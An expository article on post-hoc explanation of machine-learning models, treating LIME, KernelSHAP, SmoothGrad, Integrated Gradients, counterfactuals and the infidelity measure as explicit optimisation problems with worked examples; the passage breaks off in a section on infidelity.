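# Post-hoc explanation as an explicit optimisation problem

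## What it means to define an explanation by an objective

A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained machine-learning model behaves, without changing the model. The model is a function $f$, fitted to data, that takes an input $x$, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. Large models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the function, so a bank that refuses an applicant, or a regulator who checks the bank, needs a shorter description of what $f$ did with $x$. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act now establishes a right to an explanation, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025).

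The most common form of explanation is the attribution. If $x$ has $D$ features, say income, age and outstanding debt, an attribution is a vector of $D$ scores, one for each feature's contribution to the output. A refused applicant might see +0.2 for income, 0 for age and −0.6 for debt. The meaning of these scores depends entirely on the method used to compute them.

Post-hoc explanations usually come from heuristic explainers, which follow fixed steps instead of searching for the best value of a stated objective. SmoothGrad, a popular example, adds random noise to the input $x$ many times, computes the gradient of the model $f$ at each noisy copy (how fast the output changes as each feature changes) and averages the results. Averaging is meant to make the gradients vary less from one input to the next, and researchers measure afterwards whether it does.

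Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that it is circular to introduce a method without a formal problem or a cost function, because the method then defines the problem it solves. Their example is LIME, which fits a simple linear function to the model near one input. Its inventors never defined which features would be correct to highlight, so whatever LIME highlights counts as important. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) makes a related point about attribution methods, which are all meant to show which features matter for a prediction. They give very different answers, so they cannot all be formalising the same idea, and without a stated target nobody can work out which ones are wrong.

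The alternative is to begin with the target. One writes down a set $\mathcal{E}$ of candidate explanations and a loss $L(E; f)$, a number that is small when $E$ explains $f$ well, and then looks for

$$E^* = \arg\min_{E \in \mathcal{E}} L(E; f),$$

the candidate with the smallest loss. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, use this form with a weighted sum of losses, one for each property they want an explanation to have. The formula does not make $E^*$ a good explanation. It fixes what "good" means before anyone computes anything, so that a critic can attack the definition and an engineer can check the computation, and the two need not get in each other's way.

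### Four choices

Defining an explanation by an objective means choosing which candidate explanations to allow, what objective to score them by, what constraints to impose and what solver to run. A method specified only as a series of steps also depends on these choices, but leaves them unstated.

An early system shows the four choices plainly. Turner (2016), in *A Model Explanation System*, considered a classifier that flags possible credit-card fraud, and an analyst who wants to know why there was an alert before acting on it. The candidates are yes-or-no statements that compare some quantity with a threshold, such as "the customer spent at least $1,700 in country X today". A statement is either simple enough to be in the set or it is not, and simplicity plays no further part. The objective, which Turner maximises, is

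$$S(E) = P(E(x')=1 \mid f(x')=1) - P(E(x')=1 \mid f(x')=0),$$

that is, how much more often the statement holds among flagged inputs than among unflagged ones. If it holds for 70% of the flagged inputs and 10% of the others, it scores 0.6. A statement that is always true scores 0, and one that coincides with the classifier scores 1. There is one constraint: the statement must be true of the transaction in question, since otherwise the prize might go to an excellent rule that has nothing to do with this alert.

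Turner's solver estimates the probabilities from random samples, then picks the best threshold for each of $M$ quantities. It needs $8\log(4M/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ samples to come within $\epsilon$ of the best score with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a hundred quantities, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that is 7,190 samples, which takes little compute.

The probabilities in $S$ depend on the distribution of the inputs $x'$, so that distribution is as much a part of the objective as the formula is. In Turner's toy illustration, the chosen statements disagree with the classifier in extreme regions of the input space, but this has almost no effect on $S$ because data almost never fall there. An auditor worried about rare cases would need a different distribution and might well get a different explanation. The same caution applies when the $x'$ are altered versions of one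 particular input, drawn from what is usually called a perturbation distribution.

The same requirement can also be the objective in one method and a constraint in another. Turner restricts the candidates to simple explanations and puts accuracy in the objective. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) makes simplicity the objective and accuracy the constraint, seeking the smallest set $S$ of features whose value $v(S)$ reaches a threshold $\delta$. In one version, $v(S)$ is the probability that the model's output stays the same when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest vary at random. Several other kinds of explanation, including those that cover the whole model rather than one input, fit the same template with a different $v$.

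What the user already knows can enter as well. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, proposed a general scheme for this:

$$\arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathrm{agg}\big(\mathrm{penalty}_x(e),\ \mathrm{incompatibility}_x(e, K)\big).$$

The penalty scores the explanation $e$ as usual, $K$ stands for the user's knowledge, and agg is a rule for combining the two numbers, for example a weighted sum. "Compatible" has two opposite readings. If $K$ is a list of features the user understands, one may want an explanation that uses only those features, and so penalise every feature outside the list. Or one may want an explanation that adds something new, and so penalise every feature in the list. Jeyasothy and colleagues accept both, depending on the user. A patient is probably better off with the first, and a specialist may prefer the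 second. Writing the formula requires choosing which set of features to penalise, whereas a recipe that mentions "user knowledge" somewhere in its steps could leave that choice unclear.

Explicit choices also change how one compares methods. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports a case in which LIME obtained a lower error than an explanation that a solver had proved optimal. This was possible because LIME did not enforce one of the constraints and so searched a larger set of candidates. Its lower error is therefore not evidence of better optimisation.

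### One input, or all of them

Three properties recur in objectives for explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Robustness is how little the explanation changes between similar inputs. Sparsity is how few features the explanation uses, and it is commonly used as a measure of simplicity.

Each word covers several formulas, and faithfulness covers the most. Tadesse and colleagues use two versions of it. In one, the scores should match the gradient of $f$. In the other, the scores multiplied by the feature values should add up to the output. For the single-feature model $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$, the optimal score is 6 under the first definition, because the gradient there is 6, and 3 under the second, because $3 \times 3 = 9$.

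Faithfulness and sparsity, in these forms, concern one input at a time, so one can look for the best vector at $x$ without considering other inputs. Robustness doesn't allow this, because its loss compares the explanation at $x$ with the explanations at neighbouring inputs, which are also unknown. Those explanations should in turn be faithful and resemble the explanations at their own neighbours.

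When an objective includes robustness, the right score for one input can depend on the model's behaviour at another. Suppose a one-feature model has gradient 1 at one input and gradient 3 at a similar one. Call the two scores $a$ and $b$, and minimise $(a-1)^2 + (b-3)^2 + (a-b)^2$, where the last term encourages robustness by penalising the difference between the scores. The minimum is at $a = 5/3$ and $b = 7/3$. The first input's score is 5/3 rather than 1 because the model has a larger gradient at the second input.

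Including robustness in the objective means optimising an explanation function, a rule that assigns an explanation to every input. A finite table of vectors is enough if all the inputs that will need explaining are known in advance. But when requests arrive one at a time, as they would at a bank, Tadesse and colleagues have to reason over the entire input space to answer even one request consistently.

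### Tuning, and searching over inputs

Most heuristic explainers have settings, and adjusting them until a metric improves is optimisation in a limited sense. It searches only the explanations that the heuristic can produce under different settings, and the best of these may be far from the best explanation available.

SmoothGrad's main setting, the size $\sigma$ of the random noise, can fail to control its explanations as intended. More noise is supposed to make them more robust but less faithful. For the model $f(x)=x^3$, the gradient is $3x^2$, and averaging it over Gaussian noise gives $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$. The noise raises every score by the same amount, so the differences between inputs don't change. Tadesse and colleagues found this in their experiments on a cubic function with several features: more noise made the explanations less faithful without changing their robustness, measured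 by average squared differences. On some other functions, it made both properties worse. A direct search over explanation functions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a noise setting.

Counterfactual explanation is a different kind of neighbour, since it has had an explicit objective from the start. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people affected by automated decisions. For a classifier $f$, the problem is to find

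$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $d$ is a distance that reflects the effort of changing $x$ into $x'$. The answer is another loan application, as close as possible to the real one, which the bank would have accepted. Candidates, objective and constraint are all in plain view, but the search runs over inputs to the model. In the other problems of this section it runs over descriptions of the model. The two can share machinery all the same. Jeyasothy and colleagues applied their scheme to counterfactuals by charging extra for changes to features the user does not know about, so that a patient at risk of diabetes gets advice about running and weight instead of grams of blood sugar per litre.

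### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee for an explanation defined by an objective can mean any of three things, none of which implies another: that the solver reached the optimum, that the optimum is unique, or that the optimum serves the person who asked for the explanation.

The easiest of these questions to answer is whether the solver found the optimum, and counterfactuals show why it needs asking. A true solution to the problem above guarantees that no input closer than $x^*$ changes the decision. Günther and colleagues point out that practical algorithms do not solve that problem. They run a local search until they find some nearby input with a different label, so a closer one may exist. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, add that gradient-based solvers can return a much larger change than necessary, or miss a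 counterfactual that exists. An applicant might then be told that she needs another €10,000 of income when €2,000 would be enough.

As a remedy, Vidal and Ferry survey solvers that return a certificate of optimality, a proof that no candidate scores better. Such solvers typically rule out whole regions of the candidate set by showing that nothing inside can beat the best solution found so far. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. But by the estimates that Vidal and Ferry cite, better algorithms and hardware have together made solvers for mixed-integer linear programs between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Where exact solution is still impractical, one can run a heuristic on small instances and measure how far it falls short of the known optimum. This comparison is impossible for a method defined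 only by its procedure, because without an objective there is no optimum.

An explanation can be certified as optimal even when others are equally good. Imagine a lender who approves anyone with a high income or a house, and an applicant who has both. Either fact alone guarantees approval, so each is a smallest sufficient explanation. A solver could certify either, and an applicant who saw only one would misjudge how much the decision depended on it. Günther and colleagues note that gradients and SHAP values (which divide the output among the features using a rule from game theory) are always unique, whereas counterfactuals need not be. If the lender chooses which optimum to show, the certificate does not prevent it from choosing the one that suits its interests.

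An explanation must also be useful to its user, and faithfulness does not guarantee this. For example, Günther and colleagues consider using $f(x)$ as its own explanation. This explanation depends on the model, is specific to the input and is perfectly faithful, but it is useless. They propose judging an explanation by how much it narrows down the functions that $f$ could be. They start from a class of functions the user considers possible and keep those that agree with the prediction at $x$. An explanation is informative if the functions that also share the explanation form a strictly simpler class, meaning one with less capacity to fit random labels.

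A gradient passes this test on linear functions with bounded coefficients, because the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. It fails on the class of all bounded differentiable functions, because any function in the class can be changed in a tiny region around $x$ so that its gradient there matches, without changing its values at the points used for the test. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the user knows about $f$. Günther and colleagues also prove that a user who has reason to believe that the model's gradients and curvature are small does learn something from the gradient. For other users, they suggest that the developer vouch for an explanation across a region around $x$, which is again a claim about many inputs.

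Haufe and colleagues raise a more practical concern. Suppose a measurement $X_1$ equals the quantity of interest $Y$ minus some nuisance $X_2$ that is independent of $Y$. The best linear model recovers $Y$ exactly by adding the two features, so it gives $X_2$ the same weight as $X_1$. Something like this may happen in medicine when blood pressure is related to a disease and age is not, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so the model needs age to correct the reading. An attribution that gives age a large score then describes the model's arithmetic correctly, but a doctor would be wrong to read it as evidence that age is associated with the disease. The usual tests of faithfulness do not catch the problem, because they check whether accuracy drops when a feature is removed, and removing age does lower accuracy.

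A better solver would not fix this, because the doctor asked about the disease and the objective was about the model. Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to find out what the users of an explanation need to know before writing down a formal problem and designing a method for it. They admit that the correctness of the formalisation cannot readily be formally validated, and recommend that developers work out the formal problem with the people who will rely on the explanations.

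## LIME, SHAP and gradient methods as hidden optimisation problems

LIME, which Haufe and colleagues criticise, has an explicit objective. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) states it and gives an algorithm that only approximates its minimum. SmoothGrad and its relatives were introduced without an objective, and other researchers found one for them later.

### LIME's objective and LIME's algorithm

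To explain how a classifier treats a text, LIME represents the text as a row of ones, one for each word, and makes altered versions by switching some of the ones to zero, which deletes those words. For an image, the switches grey out patches of similar pixels. Write $z$ for an altered input and $z'$ for its row of zeros and ones. The surrogate $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, LIME's simple stand-in for the model, gives each word a weight, and the weights are the attribution. The objective is

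$$\arg\min_{g \in G} \ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

The sum is the surrogate's error. The kernel $\pi_x$ makes errors count less as the distance $D$ from the original input grows, and its width $\sigma$ sets how quickly their influence falls. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, it is zero if at most $K$ words have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise.

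That penalty makes the problem hard. A text of 100 words has about 17 trillion sets of ten words, any of which could be the best. Ribeiro and colleagues call a direct solution intractable, so they approximate it. They draw a few thousand altered texts and run the model on each. They then select $K$ words with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them to zero. Finally, they fit the weights of the selected words by weighted least squares. The fitted weights are the best ones for those words on those samples, but the Lasso may not have picked the best words.

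The software also differs from the formula in that it fits a ridge regression by default, which shrinks the weights by penalising their squares. The published $\Omega$ for text has no such penalty.

The sampling scheme also changes the objective, because an altered text influences the fit in proportion to its kernel weight times its probability of being drawn. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of words to keep, with every number equally likely. *GLIME* (2023) analyses a version of LIME in which every subset of words is equally likely. For a text of 20 words, a version that keeps only one word comes up about once in 20 draws under the first scheme and about once in 50,000 under the second. Two programs with the same kernel can therefore have different optima. *GLIME* also gives a number of samples sufficient for the weights to settle near their limit. This number grows with the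 number of features $d$ as $2^{4d}$, a factor of about a trillion at ten features. The bound is only a sufficient condition, so LIME may well settle much sooner, but the bound does not guarantee that 5,000 samples are enough.

LIME is still useful, because it can reveal a problem with a classifier even if the words it selects aren't provably the best set. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that for one of them it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

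### The kernel width

LIME would have a more serious problem even if it minimised its loss exactly. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived formulas for what LIME computes in the simple case of a linear model on tabular data, with Gaussian samples and no complexity penalty. For tabular data, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, by default at the quartiles of the data. The surrogate's only input for each feature is a one if the altered value falls in the same bin as the original, and a zero if it doesn't.

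With enough samples, each feature's weight converges to the model's slope for that feature multiplied by a factor that depends on the kernel width $\nu$. A feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero. For the model $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight further, unused features, a width of 1 gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's weight fell to zero while the first feature's did not.

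In this setting, a feature's weight is the model's average output over samples in which the feature stays in its bin, minus the average over samples in which it leaves. At some widths the two averages are equal, so the weight is zero. In one example, a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model's output rises by 1 for each unit of it, and the input's value is 0.5, which lies in the bin from 0 to 0.67. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a weight of 0.13 at $\nu = 1$, zero at $\nu \approx 0.70$ and −0.11 at $\nu = 0.5$. At $\nu = 0.5$, the values outside the bin are on average higher than those inside it, so the average output is lower when the feature stays in the bin. A user would conclude that the feature counts against the applicant, even though the model's output rises with it.

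Each of these weights exactly minimises its own loss, so a better solver would not change them. The problem is the kernel width, a free parameter of the loss that nobody knows how to set. With a very wide kernel, a simple function has to approximate the whole model. With a very narrow one, only samples in which every feature stays in its bin still count, so the surrogate is a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled rule for choosing a width between these extremes. They measured distance between the inputs, whereas the default software measures it between the rows of zeros and ones, so the critical widths above will not apply exactly to that software.

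Garreau and von Luxburg's second analysis, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), covers the default software. LIME's weights remain proportional to the slopes of a linear model, but for models that partition the input space, such as decision trees, LIME produces artefacts that may mislead. The surrogate is not guaranteed to reproduce the prediction being explained, and Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) observed that LIME systematically fails to do so.

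### Weights that give Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's regression and replaced its kernel, which they considered a heuristic choice. They wanted the solution to equal the Shapley values, the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP, which treats the $M$ features as players and the model's output as the payoff they share. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

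$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is the average change in output when feature $i$ joins, over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income and either a house or a guarantor, and an applicant has all three. These three features can be added in six orders. Income turns refusal into approval in four of them, the house in one and the guarantor in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the house and the guarantor.

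A uniqueness theorem supports this rule. Lundberg and Lee require that the scores and a base value add up to the output, that absent features score zero, and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three requirements.

KernelSHAP obtains them by regression. It minimises

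$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\,\Big(\phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. For the lender, this means $\phi_0 = 0$ and the three scores add up to 1. The other six sets all have weight 1/3. The house and the guarantor are interchangeable, so both get the same score $b$, and income gets $1-2b$. The six squared errors add up to $12b^2 - 4b + 1$, which is smallest at $b = 1/6$, so income gets 2/3, as before.

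A different kernel would have given different scores. If all eight sets have equal weight and none has to fit exactly, the best scores are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and the surrogate predicts an approval of −1/4 for an applicant with none of the three features. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that several choices of weights give recognisable coefficients. The choice of kernel matters most when features interact, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the Shapley kernel and LIME's kernel divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently.

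In practice, the regression rarely includes every set of features. It would need $2^M$ terms, more than a billion for thirty features, so the software samples some of the sets. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that the regression is certain to return the Shapley values only when it includes every set, and that a sample gives an approximation. Programmers must also remove the infinite weights. They can eliminate two variables algebraically or, like the R and Python package *shapr* (2025), replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million.

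Lundberg and Lee chose KernelSHAP's error weights so that the solution would be the Shapley values, whereas a designer would usually choose weights according to which errors matter most to a user. Others had already found such weights. *shapr* credits the least-squares form to Charnes and colleagues, who published it in 1988, long before anybody used it to explain a model.

The regression does not determine the model's output when a feature is "absent", so that output has to be defined separately. One can average over values of the missing features drawn independently of the present ones, or over values that tend to occur with them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such choices, point out that the two averages agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a table records income twice and a model reads only the first column. Independent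 averaging gives the second column a score of zero, while averaging over values that occur together gives each column half the credit, because either one reveals the income. Both sets of scores are correct Shapley values, but for different functions $v$.

### Eight methods, one template

Explanations of the same prediction often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace the disagreement to differences in what the methods minimise. In their framework, local function approximation, an explanation is the solution of

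$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\ \ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

The random variable $\xi$ alters the input $x$, its distribution $Z$ defines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ compares the surrogate $g$ with the model $f$ on the altered input. Han and colleagues call a loss valid if its expected value is zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree throughout the neighbourhood. They prove that eight popular methods fit this template with a linear $g$, some exactly and others in a limit.

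| Method | How it alters the input | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | adds Gaussian noise of vanishing size | gradients |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | gradients |
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | multiplies the whole input by a number close to 1 | gradients |
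| LIME | sets random features to zero, with LIME's kernel | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | sets random features to zero, with the Shapley kernel | outputs |
| Occlusion | sets one feature at a time to zero | changes in output |

SmoothGrad shows how a recipe can turn out to be a solution. Suppose one wants the single vector $w$ that comes closest, on average, to the gradients at noisy copies of $x$. Let $m = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\xi)]$ be the mean of those gradients. Then

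$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x+\xi) - w\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x+\xi) - m\|^2 + \|m - w\|^2,$$

because the cross term is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\xi) - m]$, which is zero. Only the last term depends on $w$, and it vanishes at $w = m$. The best vector is the mean gradient, which is exactly what SmoothGrad computes. The same holds for any finite set of noisy copies. The other term on the right measures how much the gradients vary, and so how badly even the best vector describes the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad does not report it.

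The choice of neighbourhood can change the result a great deal. The function $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, a common building block of neural networks, has gradient 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its gradient at $x = 0.5$ is 1. At the same point, SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 1 gives about 0.69, the probability that the noisy input is positive. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to $x$. With a baseline of −1, the line is 1.5 long and only 0.5 of it lies above zero, so the average is about 0.33. All three numbers are correct for the same function, each over its own neighbourhood, although no input has a gradient of 0.69 or 0.33.

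Integrated Gradients then multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, here 1.5, and returns 0.5, the difference between the outputs at the two ends. Because of this multiplication, it can disagree with other methods even on a linear model. For $f(x) = 3x$ at $x = 2$, SmoothGrad returns the slope, 3, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns 6, the slope times the input. Han and colleagues propose as a sanity check that a linear explanation of a linear model should recover the model's coefficients. For continuous data, they therefore recommend the methods that add noise, or a version of Integrated Gradients without the multiplication. That advice suits a user who wants to know how the output responds to changes in the input, but a user who wants to divide the output among the inputs has reason to keep the multiplication.

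Setting features to zero can also miss a feature's effect. At $x = 1$, the function $\sin(\pi x)$ has value 0 and slope $-\pi$. Replacing $x$ with zero gives 0 as well, so LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion would all assign the feature zero effect.

Han and colleagues tested these results on data about life expectancy and home-equity loans, explaining 100 predictions in each experiment. Standard implementations of the methods gave explanations very similar to those from the corresponding instances of the template. They also altered the features that each method had ranked least important and measured how much the prediction moved. When they replaced those features with zero, the five methods that rescale the input or set parts of it to zero did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which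 method does best in a benchmark. Someone who wants to hide what a model does can also exploit the neighbourhood, because a model can mislead explainers that rely on sampled inputs, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020).

### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues use the template to derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. For a model $f$, a class $G$ of simple functions and a valid loss, let $d(f, G)$ be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any function in $G$ can achieve. However accurate an explanation $g^*$ in $G$ is in the neighbourhood for which it was made, there is another neighbourhood of $x$ in which its largest loss is at least $d(f, G)$.

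To prove this, we choose the new neighbourhood to be the straight line from $x$ to the input on which $g^*$ does worst. The loss at that input is the worst loss of $g^*$ over all inputs, which can't be smaller than the best worst-case loss in the class.

For $\max(0, x)$ on inputs between −1 and 1, the best straight line has a worst squared error of 1/16. The tangent at 0.5, $g(x) = x$, matches the function exactly for all positive inputs but has a squared error of 1 at −1.

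The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where an explanation does badly may extend to an input that no user cares about, and the theorem bounds the largest loss in that neighbourhood, not the average. If $f$ belongs to $G$, then $d(f, G) = 0$ and the theorem is vacuous. It still supports the sensible advice that anyone asking for the best explanation needs to specify the neighbourhood in which it has to be good.

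### Impossibility results for complete methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) reaches a more damaging conclusion about SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output on a baseline. Both are also linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get alone.

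With one feature and a single baseline input, completeness alone determines the score, regardless of how the model behaves near $x$. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another's rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls, and is still falling as it passes through 1 at the input. A complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. An applicant who slightly increased the feature because its score was positive would raise the output of the first model but lower that of the second.

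The general theorem treats the user as somebody running a statistical test. The user sees only the scores and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near $x$, for instance whether its output rises or falls with income. Specificity is the probability of a correct verdict for models with the first behaviour, sensitivity the same for models with the second, and each refers to the worst case among all such models. For any complete and linear method,

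$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

and a coin toss already achieves 1. The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must give some probability to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that follow any given behaviour near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second. The proof leaves the model alone near $x$ and bends it further away until the score takes whatever value one likes.

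A worst case over all possible models need not resemble the models people train, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived functions. First, they prove that for models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, certain baselines give the score at $x = 1$ the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range to measure how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting both whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

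These results bear on real decisions. In a study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues discuss, the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is not valid in general.

They advise defining the task concretely and then querying the model. For example, if an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, one can run the model on twenty incomes near the real one and compare the outputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem needs complicated functions and leaves no clear way forward. It proves its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, then shows that scores for groups of features avoid this result. The second objection seems unfair because direct queries are a way forward, although they replace general-purpose attribution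 rather than repair it.

### Having a loss and choosing one

Tadesse and colleagues contrast their approach with methods such as SmoothGrad and LIME, which they say encourage a property heuristically by designing a computation. One could object that the difference is only in presentation. SmoothGrad is the exact solution of an optimisation problem, and LIME is an approximate solution of one stated in the original LIME paper.

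The objection is mathematically correct but too easy to make, because every method minimises at least the squared distance to its own output. Han and colleagues' condition on valid losses excludes such trivial cases, and their template does not cover several well-known methods for neural networks, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. We therefore learn something about a method by showing that it fits the template.

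But a loss discovered afterwards may not be one that anybody wanted to minimise, and it may not be unique. Han and colleagues show that the mean gradient also minimises the expected squared error of a linear surrogate's output under Gaussian noise. SmoothGrad therefore solves at least two different problems, and its procedure gives no reason to choose one over the other as its objective. Neither loss compares the explanation at $x$ with the explanations at neighbouring inputs, so neither measures robustness, an omission that anyone who started by writing down the loss would have noticed. This helps explain why more noise did not improve robustness in the cubic example of Tadesse and colleagues, since adding noise only widens the neighbourhood whose gradients the vector has to match.

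A method can also optimise an explicit objective without running a search. Han and colleagues suggest a sparse version of SmoothGrad that adds a penalty for every non-zero score, and they expect it to need a special solver because it has no closed-form solution. With a linear surrogate, however, the decomposition above gives a closed-form solution, which keeps each mean gradient whose square exceeds the penalty and sets the others to zero. This is again a fixed procedure, and it takes very little computation, but it is derived from a stated preference, so its user knows what each zero means and can argue about the size of the penalty.

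An explicit loss can also be the wrong one. When KernelSHAP includes every set of features, it solves its regression exactly, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to it. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give importance to features with no statistical association with the target, like age in the blood-pressure example. The objectives in this section reward imitating the model or dividing its output fairly, and a user may need neither. A user who wants to know how far the output will move under particular changes to the input can use the error in predicting those movements as the loss, which is the idea behind a measure called infidelity.

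## The attribution that best predicts the effect of perturbations

One way to read an attribution is as a forecast. If some features change, multiply each change by the feature's score, add up the products, and the sum should be the change in the model's output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, made the error of this forecast into an objective. Let $I$ be a random vector of changes, which one subtracts from the input $x$. The infidelity of an attribution $\phi$ is

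$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

the expected squared gap between the drop in output that $\phi$ predicts and the actual drop. The distribution of $I$ is the perturbation distribution, and the user has to choose it. Yeh and colleagues have large changes in mind, such as blacking out a square of an image or replacing the whole input with a baseline.

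An earlier measure was the correlation between the summed scores of a group of features and the effect of deleting the group. Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a squared error because the squared error is easier to optimise. Its optimum has a closed form.

### The least-squares solution

Write $\Delta(I) = f(x) - f(x-I)$ for the actual drop, and let $A = \mathbb{E}[II^\top]$ and $b = \mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)]$. Expanding the square gives

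$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \phi^\top A \phi - 2 b^\top \phi + \mathbb{E}[\Delta(I)^2].$$

The gradient with respect to $\phi$ is $2A\phi - 2b$, so every optimum satisfies $A\phi = b$. If $A$ has an inverse, the only optimum is $\phi^* = A^{-1}b$. This is ordinary linear regression without a constant term, with the perturbations as data and the drops in output as targets. It requires running the model many times (Yeh and colleagues drew 20,000 perturbations for each optimum) but no access to its gradients. The main difficulty is the size of $A$, which has about 2.5 billion entries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues merged pixels into two-by-two blocks to save memory.

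They write the solution in another form, which shows its relation to older methods. The drop $\Delta(I)$ equals $I \cdot \mathrm{IG}(I)$, where $\mathrm{IG}(I)$ is the average gradient on the line from $x-I$ to $x$. Hence

$$\phi^* = A^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[II^\top\, \mathrm{IG}(I)\big],$$

a weighted average of Integrated Gradients over many baselines, somewhat as SmoothGrad averages gradients. Particular perturbation distributions lead back to familiar explanations. Tiny changes to one feature at a time give the gradient. Deleting one feature at a time gives Occlusion, once one multiplies each score by the feature's value. Yeh and colleagues also obtain the Shapley values, by drawing deletions in proportion to the Shapley kernel. Strictly, no probability distribution does this, because the kernel is infinite when every feature is deleted. The result holds as a limit in which that deletion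 takes almost all of the probability.

### When many attributions tie

For any vector $v$, $v^\top A v = \mathbb{E}[(v \cdot I)^2]$. The matrix $A$ is therefore singular exactly when some non-zero $v$ is perpendicular to every perturbation that can occur. Adding a multiple of such a $v$ to an attribution changes none of its forecasts, so its infidelity stays the same.

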